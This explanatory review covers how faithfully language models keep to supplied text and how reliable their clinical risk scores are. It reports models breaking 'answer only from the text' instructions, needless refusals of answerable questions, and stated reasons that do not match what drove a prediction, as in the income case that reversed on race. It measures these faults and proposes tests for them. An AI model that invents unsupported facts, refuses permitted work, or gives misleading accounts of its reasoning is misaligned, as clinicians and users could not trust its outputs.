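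In one example from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a short biography of the singer Camila Cabello and asked for her native language, with an instruction to answer only from the text. One version falsely stated that it was Catalan. The model answered "Catalan", though its response described this as odd for someone born in Havana. In another version they deleted the sentence about her language, so the right response was "I don't know". The model answered "Spanish", because Spanish is the official language of Cuba.

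So the same model followed the instruction when the text contained an answer but broke it when the text didn't. The answer "Spanish" is also true and a sensible inference from her birthplace. A model that lists diabetes for a patient on metformin is making the same kind of inference.

Researchers only partly understand how supplied text and stored knowledge interact inside a model. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, cite work arguing that the two share attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. If so, it would be hard to block one without disturbing the other.

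In their own experiment, they gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, two conflicting documents and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It did so in only 35.3% of cases, yet its internal activity during the answer showed almost perfectly which document it was following (AUROC 0.994). Notes in a patient's record can also conflict. A larger model would probably disclose more of these conflicts, but a bare list of drivers has no place to mention them.

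### The same question with and without its answer

Older benchmarks such as FaithEval and ClashEval tested models on texts that lack the answer or contradict what a model has learned. They usually paired each kind of text with different questions, so a model's score could depend on the questions as much as on the texts. PFaithBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, uses each question twice, with two nearly identical texts, only one of which contains the answer.

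The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs, built from public question sets. In 1,000 of them, the answer depends on facts from several passages, and the researchers replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the rest, Qwen3-32B rewrote the text to remove the key fact, and two postgraduate students discarded the rewrites that still revealed the answer. In one pair, the full text dates the start of compulsory schooling in Massachusetts to 1852, while the altered text mentions compulsory schooling without a place or year. Another 791 pairs use texts that contain a false fact, as the Catalan biography does.

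The prompt begins "Answer the question based only on the provided contexts" and warns that these may not support an answer. The model should reason step by step from the contexts if they do support one, and otherwise output "I don't know" instead of guessing. This is more explicit than "Do not add external facts", which doesn't specify what to do when a fact is missing.

A second model then labels each response as correct (C), wrong (W) or "I don't know" (IDK). With y⁺ for the response to the sufficient text and y⁻ for the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are:

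| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | P(y⁻ ∈ {C, W}) | Answers although the text lacks the answer |
| Over-abstention | P(y⁺ = IDK) | Declines although the text has the answer |
| Knowledge leakage | P(y⁻ = C) | Gives the reference answer without the evidence for it |
| Strict accuracy | P(y⁺ = C and y⁻ = IDK) | Gets both halves of the pair right |

Zhang and colleagues count 39 models, but they count a model's reasoning mode as a separate model, so there are 27 different ones. All have downloadable weights, and the newest are from April 2026. The table gives averages over the four parts of the benchmark.

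| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 33.8% | 8.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 56.4% | 4.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |

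Llama-3.3-70B answered about a third of the questions that the supplied text couldn't answer, despite an explicit instruction and an easy way to decline. On these averages, 34 of the 39 entries erred more by answering than by abstaining. The entry with the best strict accuracy, 64.4%, still made a mistake on more than a third of the pairs.

Models seem especially prone to over-answering when the supplied text contains only part of the necessary evidence. Gemma-4-31B over-answered 38.8% of the time when one of several necessary passages was missing, compared with 20% or less on the other parts of the benchmark. Patient records are usually incomplete in this way, listing a drug but no diagnosis, or a symptom but no test result.

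Turning on reasoning mode raised over-answering in ten of the twelve models that offer it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models over-answer in general because reinforcement learning usually rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a failure, so they learn to attempt everything. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why reasoning mode helped Qwen3.5-9B so much yet raised over-answering by more than 20 percentage points in the 4B and 27B versions. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the test didn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. Anyone choosing a model for this purpose has to test the exact version and mode, since results for related versions are a poor guide.

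### Remembered answers and made-up ones

An unsupported answer can come from the model's stored knowledge or be made up, and the leakage measure is meant to distinguish the two. In the Llama family, leakage averaged 14.7% and over-answering 36.4%, which suggests that most of the unsupported answers were wrong.

But that comparison understates leakage. The reference answer in the false-fact pairs is the false one, so "Spanish" counts as wrong for Cabello, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a typical case of leakage. If those pairs contributed almost nothing, leakage accounts for about half of the Llama models' unsupported answers on the rest of the benchmark, and about a fifth for the Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on. Lucky guesses inflate these estimates, since some questions ask the model to compare two things and a random guess would often be right.

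Within most model families, leakage increased with size. Larger models have more outside knowledge with which to fill gaps in the supplied text. In medicine, this could make an invented risk factor harder to spot, because a model with more medical knowledge can produce one that fits the patient.

The false-fact texts give the clearest evidence of stored knowledge overriding the supplied text. When the text was true, Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly 86.4% of the time. When the text contained a false answer, it gave that answer only 34.5% of the time, declined to answer 13.8% of the time, and gave some other answer about 52% of the time. Misreading can't explain much of this, because the model gave a wrong answer to only about 7% of the true texts. No model in the benchmark gave the false text's answer more than 55% of the time.

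The instruction forbade ignoring a false statement about a celebrity, even though doing so may be good judgment. A patient's record can be just as surprising and still be correct. For example, it may say that a patient takes metformin to prevent diabetes. A model that assumes the patient already has diabetes, the usual reason for taking metformin, would then list diabetes as a driver of risk and contradict the record.

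### Unsupported answers against needless refusals

Olmo-3-7B gave the fewest unsupported answers of any model tested, but it also refused nearly half of the questions it could have answered. Whether it is better than Llama-3.3-70B depends on how often the text lacks the answer. If the two errors are equally harmful, Olmo-3-7B is better only when more than two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. If half are unanswerable, an unsupported answer has to be at least twice as harmful as a needless refusal for Olmo-3-7B to be better. This comparison still overstates Olmo-3-7B's performance, because when the text was sufficient it answered correctly only 37.9% of the time, against 72.8% for Llama-3.3-70B.

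Training can move a model along this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a simple scoring rule. With an insufficient text, the model earned +1 for "I don't know" and −1 for any answer. With a sufficient text, it earned +1 for the correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. They then varied the share of training questions that came with a sufficient text. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the questions that need only one passage:

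| Share of training questions with a sufficient text | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4% | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| 0% | 2.2% | 80.1% | 0% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |

The extremes are useless, but the middle rows are encouraging. An even mix cut over-answering by more than two-thirds and raised over-abstention by only a few points. Training could therefore correct much of the original model's over-answering, which did not reflect a limit on its ability. The trained models did about as well as the original on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions.

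The choice of training examples matters as much as the mix. In another experiment, the answerable training questions all needed several passages and the unanswerable ones all needed a single passage. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.4% of unanswerable multi-passage questions and refused 61.7% of answerable single-passage questions. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the evidence was there. Similarly, if a hospital took all its examples of missing information from one clinic, the model might learn to decline whenever a record is laid out like that clinic's.

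In longer answers, a model can write less instead of refusing. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes training that rewarded Qwen3-4B only for claims that the evidence supported. The model's grounding score, as measured by one LLM judge, rose from 0.149 to 0.324, while the average number of claims fell from 23.9 to 20.3. Rewarding only coverage of the expected points raised the number of claims to 46.1 and lowered the grounding score to 0.082. In a second model, rewarding only grounding cut coverage from 0.231 to 0.139. A list of drivers could also become more faithful by leaving some out, so an audit has to count omissions too.

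### Leading closed models on grounded writing

PFaithBench doesn't include the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The closest test for those is FACTS Grounding, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated with new judges. Each task supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words), a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, law and medicine. One task printed in the paper asks for a summary of a study of pregnancy after 40.

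An answer passes only if the supplied material supports every claim that needs support. It must also address the request properly, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. The next table compares these scores with those from a companion test, in which models answer factual questions from stored knowledge alone.

| Model | Grounding | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
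| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%. Models released since then may well do better, but newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro has much more factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did worse at keeping to a document, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 percentage points below GPT-5.

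A score of 76% means that 24% of answers failed, some because they didn't address the request rather than because they contained an invention. The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers, and the published rates imply that people accepted 252 and rejected 68.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly rejected, of 252 |
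|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

The judges' combined scores for this set would have averaged about 70%, whereas people gave it 79%. The published scores may therefore be too low overall, and a model whose style suits the judges could gain several points without being more faithful. Large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5 and o3, are more trustworthy than small ones.

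Llama-3.3-70B performs much better on another test than on PFaithBench. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, an LLM judge from Vectara that works from human-labelled examples of hallucinations. It assesses summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives Llama-3.3-70B a hallucination rate of 16.44%, about half its over-answering rate in PFaithBench. The two tests use different judges, but PFaithBench is also harder because it deliberately asks for the one piece of information missing from the text, whereas a model can always summarise the text it is given.

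### From short questions to patients' records

A prompt for a risk score falls between those two tasks. It doesn't ask about a particular missing fact, so a model can often fill its list with drivers that are in the record. But over-answering is likely to matter when a sparse history contains nothing relevant. The "insufficient evidence" field in Gao and colleagues' prompt may not prevent it, because PFaithBench offered "I don't know" for every question and most models still over-answered often. Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the Llama-3-8B in Gao and colleagues' pipeline, did so 48.7% of the time.

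None of these percentages can be used as an estimate for driver lists. PFaithBench texts are short and have one right answer, whereas a patient's record may contain a hundred notes, with repetitions and corrections. FACTS Grounding uses longer documents, but its designers told task writers to avoid anything that needs expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. Estimating a patient's risk needs expert knowledge and usually reasoning.

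No patient record contains the patient's risk of a stroke next year. By PFaithBench's standard, every record is therefore an insufficient text, and the only faithful risk score is "I don't know". So the benchmark's measures can apply to the drivers but not to the score.

The benchmark's standard is stricter than a doctor would want, even for drivers. Its judge treats a guess as an answer even when it comes with a disclaimer, so "probably Spanish, though the text doesn't say" counts as over-answering. The same rule would penalise a driver marked as an inference, such as "probable diabetes, since he takes metformin".

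The paired design would still work well in medicine if the model were allowed a third answer. Researchers could prepare two copies of a record, one listing type 2 diabetes and metformin and the other only metformin, and ask whether the patient has diabetes. The model would answer "stated", "suggested" or "not recorded". It would be over-answering if it chose "stated" for both copies, and over-abstaining if it chose "not recorded" for both. A careful doctor would answer "suggested" for the second copy.

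## Experiments that change the record and watch the score

Rezk, Cabanillas Silva and Dahlweid (2024), in *LLMs for clinical risk prediction*, gave GPT-4 the records of 190 hospital patients and asked it to assess each patient's risk of delirium (sudden confusion). Their percentages imply that it missed 35 of the 92 positive cases and raised one false alarm. In some cases GPT-4 identified the right facts and explained them correctly, but reported no risk because delirium had not already occurred.

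The study is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 could read only 8,000 tokens at the time, so the researchers dropped the oldest data from long records. All three researchers worked for Dedalus Healthcare, which sells the predictor that beat GPT-4 in the comparison. But those cases show how an audit could pass every driver on a list even when the drivers suggested the opposite of the score.

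This can happen because a language model's score need not follow from the risk factors it lists. For example, a model could give every 71-year-old man a score of 0.40 and still list atrial fibrillation, copied correctly from the patient's record.

Facts that the model doesn't list can also change its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and named occupation as the main reason. The researchers then changed the person's race from white to Black and marital status from never married to divorced. The prediction reversed, although the occupation was the same and the explanation had not mentioned race or marital status. The researchers are more positive about explanations overall and argue that they help people predict what a model will do.

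### How to delete a driver

A deletion test checks whether a listed driver affects the score:

1. Run the full record through the prompt several times and average the scores.
2. Delete the driver everywhere it appears, leave everything else alone, and average the same number of new scores.
3. Put the driver back, delete a fact of similar length that the model didn't list, and average again.
4. Compare the two changes.

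The invented stroke patient's record mentions atrial fibrillation twice, so both entries have to go. The scores below are also invented.

| Version of the record | Five scores | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.40, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| Without atrial fibrillation | 0.15, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Without metformin | 0.35, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
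| Without the wrist fracture | 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

Atrial fibrillation clearly affects this score. Metformin is the only support for the diabetes driver. Deleting it changes the score hardly more than deleting the fracture does, so there is no good evidence that diabetes affected the score. The transient ischaemic attack was never in the record, so it can't be deleted. A tester could instead add "no previous transient ischaemic attack" and see whether the score falls.

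Five runs per version are enough to detect only large effects. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, two averages of five can easily differ by 0.06 through chance. Twenty runs per version would halve that margin.

A score that stays the same after a deletion is harder to interpret than one that changes. CHA₂DS₂-VASc gives the same number of points for a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack, or both. If a patient has had both, deleting either one leaves the total unchanged, even though the calculator uses both. A tester therefore also has to delete related facts together. The score may also stay the same because the model infers a deleted diagnosis from a drug that remains in the record.

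It would be quicker to ask the model what would have changed its score. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man predicted to have a high risk of heart disease, partly because his systolic blood pressure is 135. The model's answer might be that a reading of 110 would have led it to predict low risk. The study found that the changes models suggest usually do alter the prediction when tested, but are much larger than necessary. A doctor who believed the answer could wrongly conclude that a reading of 120 would still mean high risk.

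### Deletion tests on models' own reasons

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model chose an answer and cited five clinical concepts to support it. The researchers then removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked it again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts removed.

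That figure probably understates how much the cited concepts mattered. A model could go from 95% to 60% sure of an answer and still choose the same letter, whereas a risk score would show the drop. Exam questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. The answer changed less often when it had been correct (21.2% of concepts) than when it had been wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that correct answers can come from shortcuts, but overlapping clues would produce the same pattern.

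Some of the changes that did occur may be noise. In the worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, GPT-4o mini's answer changed after three of the five deletions. Two of those three deletions were of DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, which the model had inferred. The printed case description mentions neither, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. In a separate test of the same question, the answer also changed after one of three rewordings meant to keep all the clinical details.

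The researchers did not delete uncited facts as a control, so the study doesn't show how often the answer changes when one is removed. This weakens the finding that the concepts seemed to matter least where a model's answers were most consistent across repeated runs, because an unstable answer will often change whatever the researchers delete.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) did include a control, though it used clinical-trial protocols instead of patient records. The task was to predict outcomes such as whether a trial would finish or stop early. Shen deleted the passages that a model cited, then compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random passages. If the two effects are about equal, the citations identify what the model relied on no better than chance.

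Shen's alternative to a language model's own citations is a small statistical model that calculates its prediction from named concepts in the protocol:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here p is the predicted probability, b is a constant, and each z is 1 if the protocol contains that concept and 0 if it doesn't. Each concept present multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, e^w. The formula calculates p directly from the concepts, much as a stroke calculator gets its score from points. Explanations based on these concepts did better in the deletion tests than the language models' own explanations.

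Jang and colleagues got the best result for a language model, using a small one that writes rationales for both survival and death. For 1,000 patients, they had GPT-5.1 find the measurements cited in sentences from the rationale for the predicted outcome, then erased those measurements and reran the model. As a control, they erased the same number of values at random.

Random erasure barely changed the predictions, but erasing cited measurements changed them more as more were erased. Once everything cited was gone, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance, meaning the predictions tended to reverse. This would be expected, because the erasure removed the evidence for the predicted outcome and left the evidence against it. The model's new rationales also mostly dropped the points whose evidence had been erased.

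This is good evidence that the score depended on the cited measurements, although the control was fairly weak. Intensive-care records contain many readings of the same measurement, so random erasure leaves most of a patient's potassium readings in place, while erasing the cited evidence may remove every abnormal one. Erasing a complete series of readings that the model didn't cite would be a harder test.

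The experiment also doesn't show that writing the rationale helped. Jang and colleagues trained another version to answer without reasoning, and it ranked patients almost as well. Its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.869 for the version with two rationales at the same stage of training.

### Why a good rating is not a deletion test

Jang and colleagues also had clinicians rate the rationales, and used an LLM judge as a cheaper proxy. The clinicians found the two-sided rationales more helpful than one-sided ones and about equally correct. These ratings are useful for assessing a text that a doctor will read, but they don't show what produced the score.

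Suppose one model's score depends heavily on a patient's platelet count, and another model gives every patient a score of 0.30. Both write the same accurate paragraph about falling platelets. Even an expert judge who reads only the record and the paragraph has to give both models the same mark. The only way to tell the models apart is to change the platelet count and rerun them.

The same limit applies to *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which splits a long patient history among several language-model agents. They read it in order and pass along a running summary. A final agent gives a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, a justification and a list of cancer-related events. GPT-5 compared the summaries with those from a single model that read the whole history at once. It rated the multi-agent system's reasoning about time better in 68% of comparisons and the single model's better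 in 23%.

The judge found that a faster version of the system wrote less detailed summaries and had weaker clinical reasoning, but this version ranked patients by lung cancer risk almost as well as the original, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.79. A system can therefore get lower ratings from the judge with little change in how well its score ranks patients.

Zeng and colleagues' human check is more useful because it is close to an audit of drivers. Two annotators compared 113 listed events from 30 patients with the records and found 102 accurate. Five of the errors concerned timing, such as calling an old finding new. The other six went beyond the evidence, such as describing a glucose test as fasting when the record didn't show that the patient had fasted. The observed error rate was about 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 17%. The 11 errors could have affected up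 to 11 of the 30 patients.

The researchers didn't delete any of these events and rescore the patients, but they did shorten the histories from a maximum of 256,000 tokens to the most recent 2,000, which lowered the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.614. So the older history matters a good deal to the scores, but this experiment can't show which events in it matter.

Doctors who review explanations may also worry about evidence that has no effect. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed suspicious evidence from diagnostic cases and rescored them. In a case of inguinal hernia, skin findings seemed to contribute to the diagnosis, which is medically implausible, but removing them didn't overturn it. In a case of lupus, a disease that often affects the skin, removing the skin findings weakened the correct diagnosis, as it should.

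### Adding facts that should not matter

A score should also stay the same when a record gains facts unrelated to the outcome. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested this with 50 synthetic psychiatric patients. Each profile had 15 features they considered relevant to the risk of hospitalization, including the current diagnosis, a depression rating, hours of sleep and alcohol intake. They then added, five at a time, up to 50 features they considered irrelevant, such as eye colour, a liking for chocolate and a preferred grocery store.

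That produced 11 versions of each patient. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini scored every version five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs (50 patients × 11 versions × 4 models × 4 prompts × 5 repeats).

Panda and colleagues defined instability as the absolute change in a patient's mean score from the 15-feature baseline:

instability = | mean score with added features − mean score at baseline |

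If a patient's mean score goes from 0.40 to either 0.46 or 0.34, the instability is 0.06. The measure therefore shows how far scores moved, but not whether irrelevant facts made patients look more or less at risk.

The neutral prompt asked only for a numerical risk score. The clinical-judgement prompt told the model to act as an expert, and the human-impact prompt emphasized personal consequences and vulnerability. The logical prompt required causal reasoning, with contributions that added up exactly to the score. The table gives the p-value for a rise in instability as the number of irrelevant features grew.

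| Model | Neutral | Clinical judgement | Human impact | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.183 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.603 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.954 | 0.005 | 0.673 |

Only ten of the 16 results in the table have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the table doesn't support the abstract's claim of a significant increase "across all models and prompts". Panda and colleagues also set a stricter threshold of about 0.004 to allow for the number of tests, and only eight results meet it, none of them from Gemini. The p-value of 0.999 for Claude with the logical prompt may even mean that instability fell as features were added, since the stated hypothesis was one-sided.

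Prompt wording also affected instability, which was highest on average with the logical prompt and lowest with the clinical-judgement prompt. The logical prompt's overall level differed clearly from the neutral prompt's for Claude and Gemini (p < 0.001 for both) but only marginally for Llama and GPT-4o mini (p = 0.042 and 0.039). Panda and colleagues suggest that asking for a numerical weight for every feature may be responsible. This is plausible, because the model then has to assign a weight even to a feature such as chocolate.

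The p-values don't show how large the changes were, and some of the instability must be due to chance. Even if the added features had no effect, two averages of five runs would rarely be identical. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected instability from chance alone would be about 0.05. Instability is zero at baseline by definition, so the increase measured after the first batch of features always includes this chance component.

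Panda and colleagues found that the first five features caused the largest shift in every model, and concluded that even a little irrelevant information can matter. Some of that shift, perhaps most of it, could be noise, which they could have measured by scoring the unchanged profiles another five times. Constant noise can't explain a continuing rise in the shift as more features are added. But they also report that the outputs became more variable, which would increase the measured shift even if the added features didn't consistently push scores up or down.

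The models' reasons are stranger than their scores. One response gave a driver's licence a weight of +0.5, as a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence". Another gave bilingualism a weight of −0.5, as possibly protective. Donating blood and picking up litter also lowered the stated risk. All of these facts were in the profiles, so neither an instruction to use only the source nor a search of the record would exclude them.

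It is unknown whether the licence affected any score. Panda and colleagues say they couldn't confirm that the stated weights matched each feature's real influence. Deleting the licence and rescoring the patient would have tested its effect directly.

Some of the 50 added features may also have been relevant. They include exercise and relationship status, which are both associated with mental health, so a small change in the score could be reasonable. The profiles are much tidier than real records, with no notes, contradictions or missing values. The mix of patients is also unusual, with 36% non-binary. Because nobody was really at risk of hospitalization, there are no outcomes to show whether the extra facts made the scores worse. Panda and colleagues argue that real records may already contain enough incidental detail to make models unreliable, but testing that requires real records.

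### The same evidence in a longer record

In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used real records from 976 pregnancies at one hospital. They wrote 1,500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions, each with an answer based on a textbook or guideline rule. They gave 17 models each question with three different inputs: only the facts needed to answer it, all records from the same day, or the patient's full history up to that point. The full histories averaged about 31,000 tokens.

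| Model | Needed facts only | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.4% | 62.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 64.0% | 48.1% | 41.3% |

All 17 models did worse with the full history than with the selected facts, although the history contained those facts. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 1.6 percentage points higher with months of extra records than with the records from a single day. MedGemma, a small medical model, did better without the extra records.

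Distracting text explains only part of the drop. Giving a model the needed facts also shows it which facts matter, and a doctor with a real patient doesn't get that hint. But a model that has to choose the drivers of a risk score from a long record doesn't get it either. Accuracy fell further as histories got longer, and models that got one question about a patient wrong were more likely to get a later question about that patient wrong.

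Xiang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell steadily as the evidence became more scattered. This is true on average, but GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash did better when they had to combine several findings from about the same time than when they needed only one finding. All four commercial models did worst when the evidence was spread over the whole pregnancy.

Most of the models in the test were small or inexpensive, and the researchers switched off reasoning mode for the open ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less. How a model accesses the record also matters, and the best approach was an agent that first worked out what the decision required and then searched the history for it.

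### Accuracy and calibration against trained predictors

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that learns from past patients with known outcomes. The tasks were to predict whether patients at a Vanderbilt hospital would be discharged within 24 hours, and whether emergency patients in Boston would be transferred to intensive care within 24 hours, using triage information. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.

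| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| Trained trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The trees performed much better, and their calibration curve was nearly perfect. GPT-3.5's risk ranking for intensive care was almost random, despite a respectable Brier score of 0.060. When an outcome is rare, a model can get a low Brier score by giving nearly everyone a very low risk.

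The discharge task was also hard for a language model, because medical knowledge from books helps little with many of its inputs. Those inputs came from audit logs, which record how staff use the computer system, and Brown and colleagues chose the 15 log features that had been most useful to a tree model.

Newer language models have narrowed the gap with conventional models, at least where training data is scarce. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on coded and numerical records, GPT-4o predicted hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.860 when given a refined prompt with examples, compared with 0.800 for the best conventional model trained on only ten examples. Fully trained conventional models still did better, and Gao and colleagues' simple counts performed well for much the same reason.

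More information didn't always help here either. GPT-5 classified hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.976 from discharge summaries alone, but this fell to 0.920 when Zhu and colleagues added the coded and numerical data to the same prompt. Discharge summaries are written after the outcome and can reveal it, so neither figure measures how well the model predicts deaths in advance. The drop is still a reason to be cautious about putting all the available data into a prompt.

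Changing the prompt can raise or lower a model's risk scores while hardly changing how they rank patients. In Kuo and colleagues' brain-haemorrhage study, all four prompts gave ChatGPT an AUROC between 0.861 and 0.874. But the share of survivors given a risk of at least 50% was 44% with the plainest prompt, 62% when the prompt included examples of past patients, and 35% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples. The examples were all patients who had died, which may well explain the higher share.

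The cutoff that best separated patients who died from those who survived was between 0.74 and 0.88 for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt, and 0.16 for the trained model. A hospital that set an alarm at 50% would therefore get very different numbers of alerts from prompts that rank patients about equally well. Kuo and colleagues reasonably advise against reading ChatGPT's outputs as risk estimates.

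Averaging repeated answers makes a score steadier but doesn't calibrate it. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) makes this point about models trained on health records to generate possible futures for a patient. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the model outputs a 60% risk. That is the readmission rate in the simulations, and only follow-up of real patients can show whether they are readmitted at the same rate.

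In the delirium study, GPT-4 avoided this problem by often answering that it had too little information to give a reliable probability. Rezk and colleagues count this as a failure, which it was for a tool meant to produce a risk score. But the answer was also accurate, because GPT-4 had no data on how often such patients became delirious.

A better prompt can help a little. When Jang and colleagues added one sentence telling gpt-oss-120b to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding, the average gap between its estimated risks and the observed death rates fell from 24 to 21 percentage points. Training on known outcomes helped far more, and the final version of their own small model had an average gap of about 4 points across five datasets.

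## Systems that check the model's evidence with code

In one design, the model only reads the record and reports what it finds, and ordinary code calculates a validated score from those findings. Deletion tests are unnecessary because the code uses the reported findings to produce the score. A doctor who corrects a finding can recalculate the score at once.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built such a system for six calculators used in emergency care, including HEART for chest pain and CURB-65 for pneumonia. For each input, the model marks the finding as present, absent or unknown and copies the shortest passage that supports its answer. Code searches the note for that exact passage and changes the input to unknown if it isn't there. The code then calculates every score the unknown inputs allow. If all those scores fall in the same risk category, the system reports it. Otherwise,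 it asks the clinician, one question at a time, about the unknown inputs that could change the category.

### Two unknown inputs in CURB-65

CURB-65 gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure (under 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) and an age of 65 or over. A score of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 moderate and 3 or more high. Many low-risk patients can go home, and doctors consider intensive care for high-risk patients.

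Suppose a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia is breathing 32 times a minute and has a blood pressure of 124/76. Her note doesn't mention confusion or urea. She has two points, for her age and her breathing, and the unknown inputs could add as many as two more. A score between 2 and 4 could mean moderate or high risk, so the system has to ask for more information. If her urea is raised, she has at least three points and is at high risk whether or not she is confused. If it is normal, the system also has to ask about confusion.

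The same two gaps lead to different questions in other patients:

| Points already documented | Possible scores | Possible categories | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | Low or moderate | One, or two if the first answer adds a point |
| 1 | 1–3 | Low, moderate or high | Two |
| 2 | 2–4 | Moderate or high | One, or two if the first answer adds nothing |
| 3 | 3–5 | High | None |

The order of the questions matters too. In Vera Zúñiga's simulated patients, 15% are confused and about 53% have raised urea. For the woman with two points, asking about urea first settles the category 53% of the time, compared with 15% for confusion. For a patient with no points, starting with confusion is better because a "no" settles the category, and 85% of the answers are "no".

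A system that treated missing findings as normal would give the woman two points and classify her risk as moderate. At the same rates, and if confusion and urea are independent, she would belong in the high category about 60% of the time.

### 1,200 simulated emergency cases

Vera Zúñiga generated 200 cases for each calculator. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the findings, and a program simulated the clinician who answered questions. The notes contained deliberately misleading details, such as readings from an earlier visit, and half the notes were designed to leave the risk category undetermined. For comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 worked as an agent that read the note, asked its own questions and ran the calculator.

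| | Ask about every gap | Ask only what could matter | Treat missing as normal | Opus 5.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Answered too early | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 0.2% |
| Risk category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Correct category, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% |

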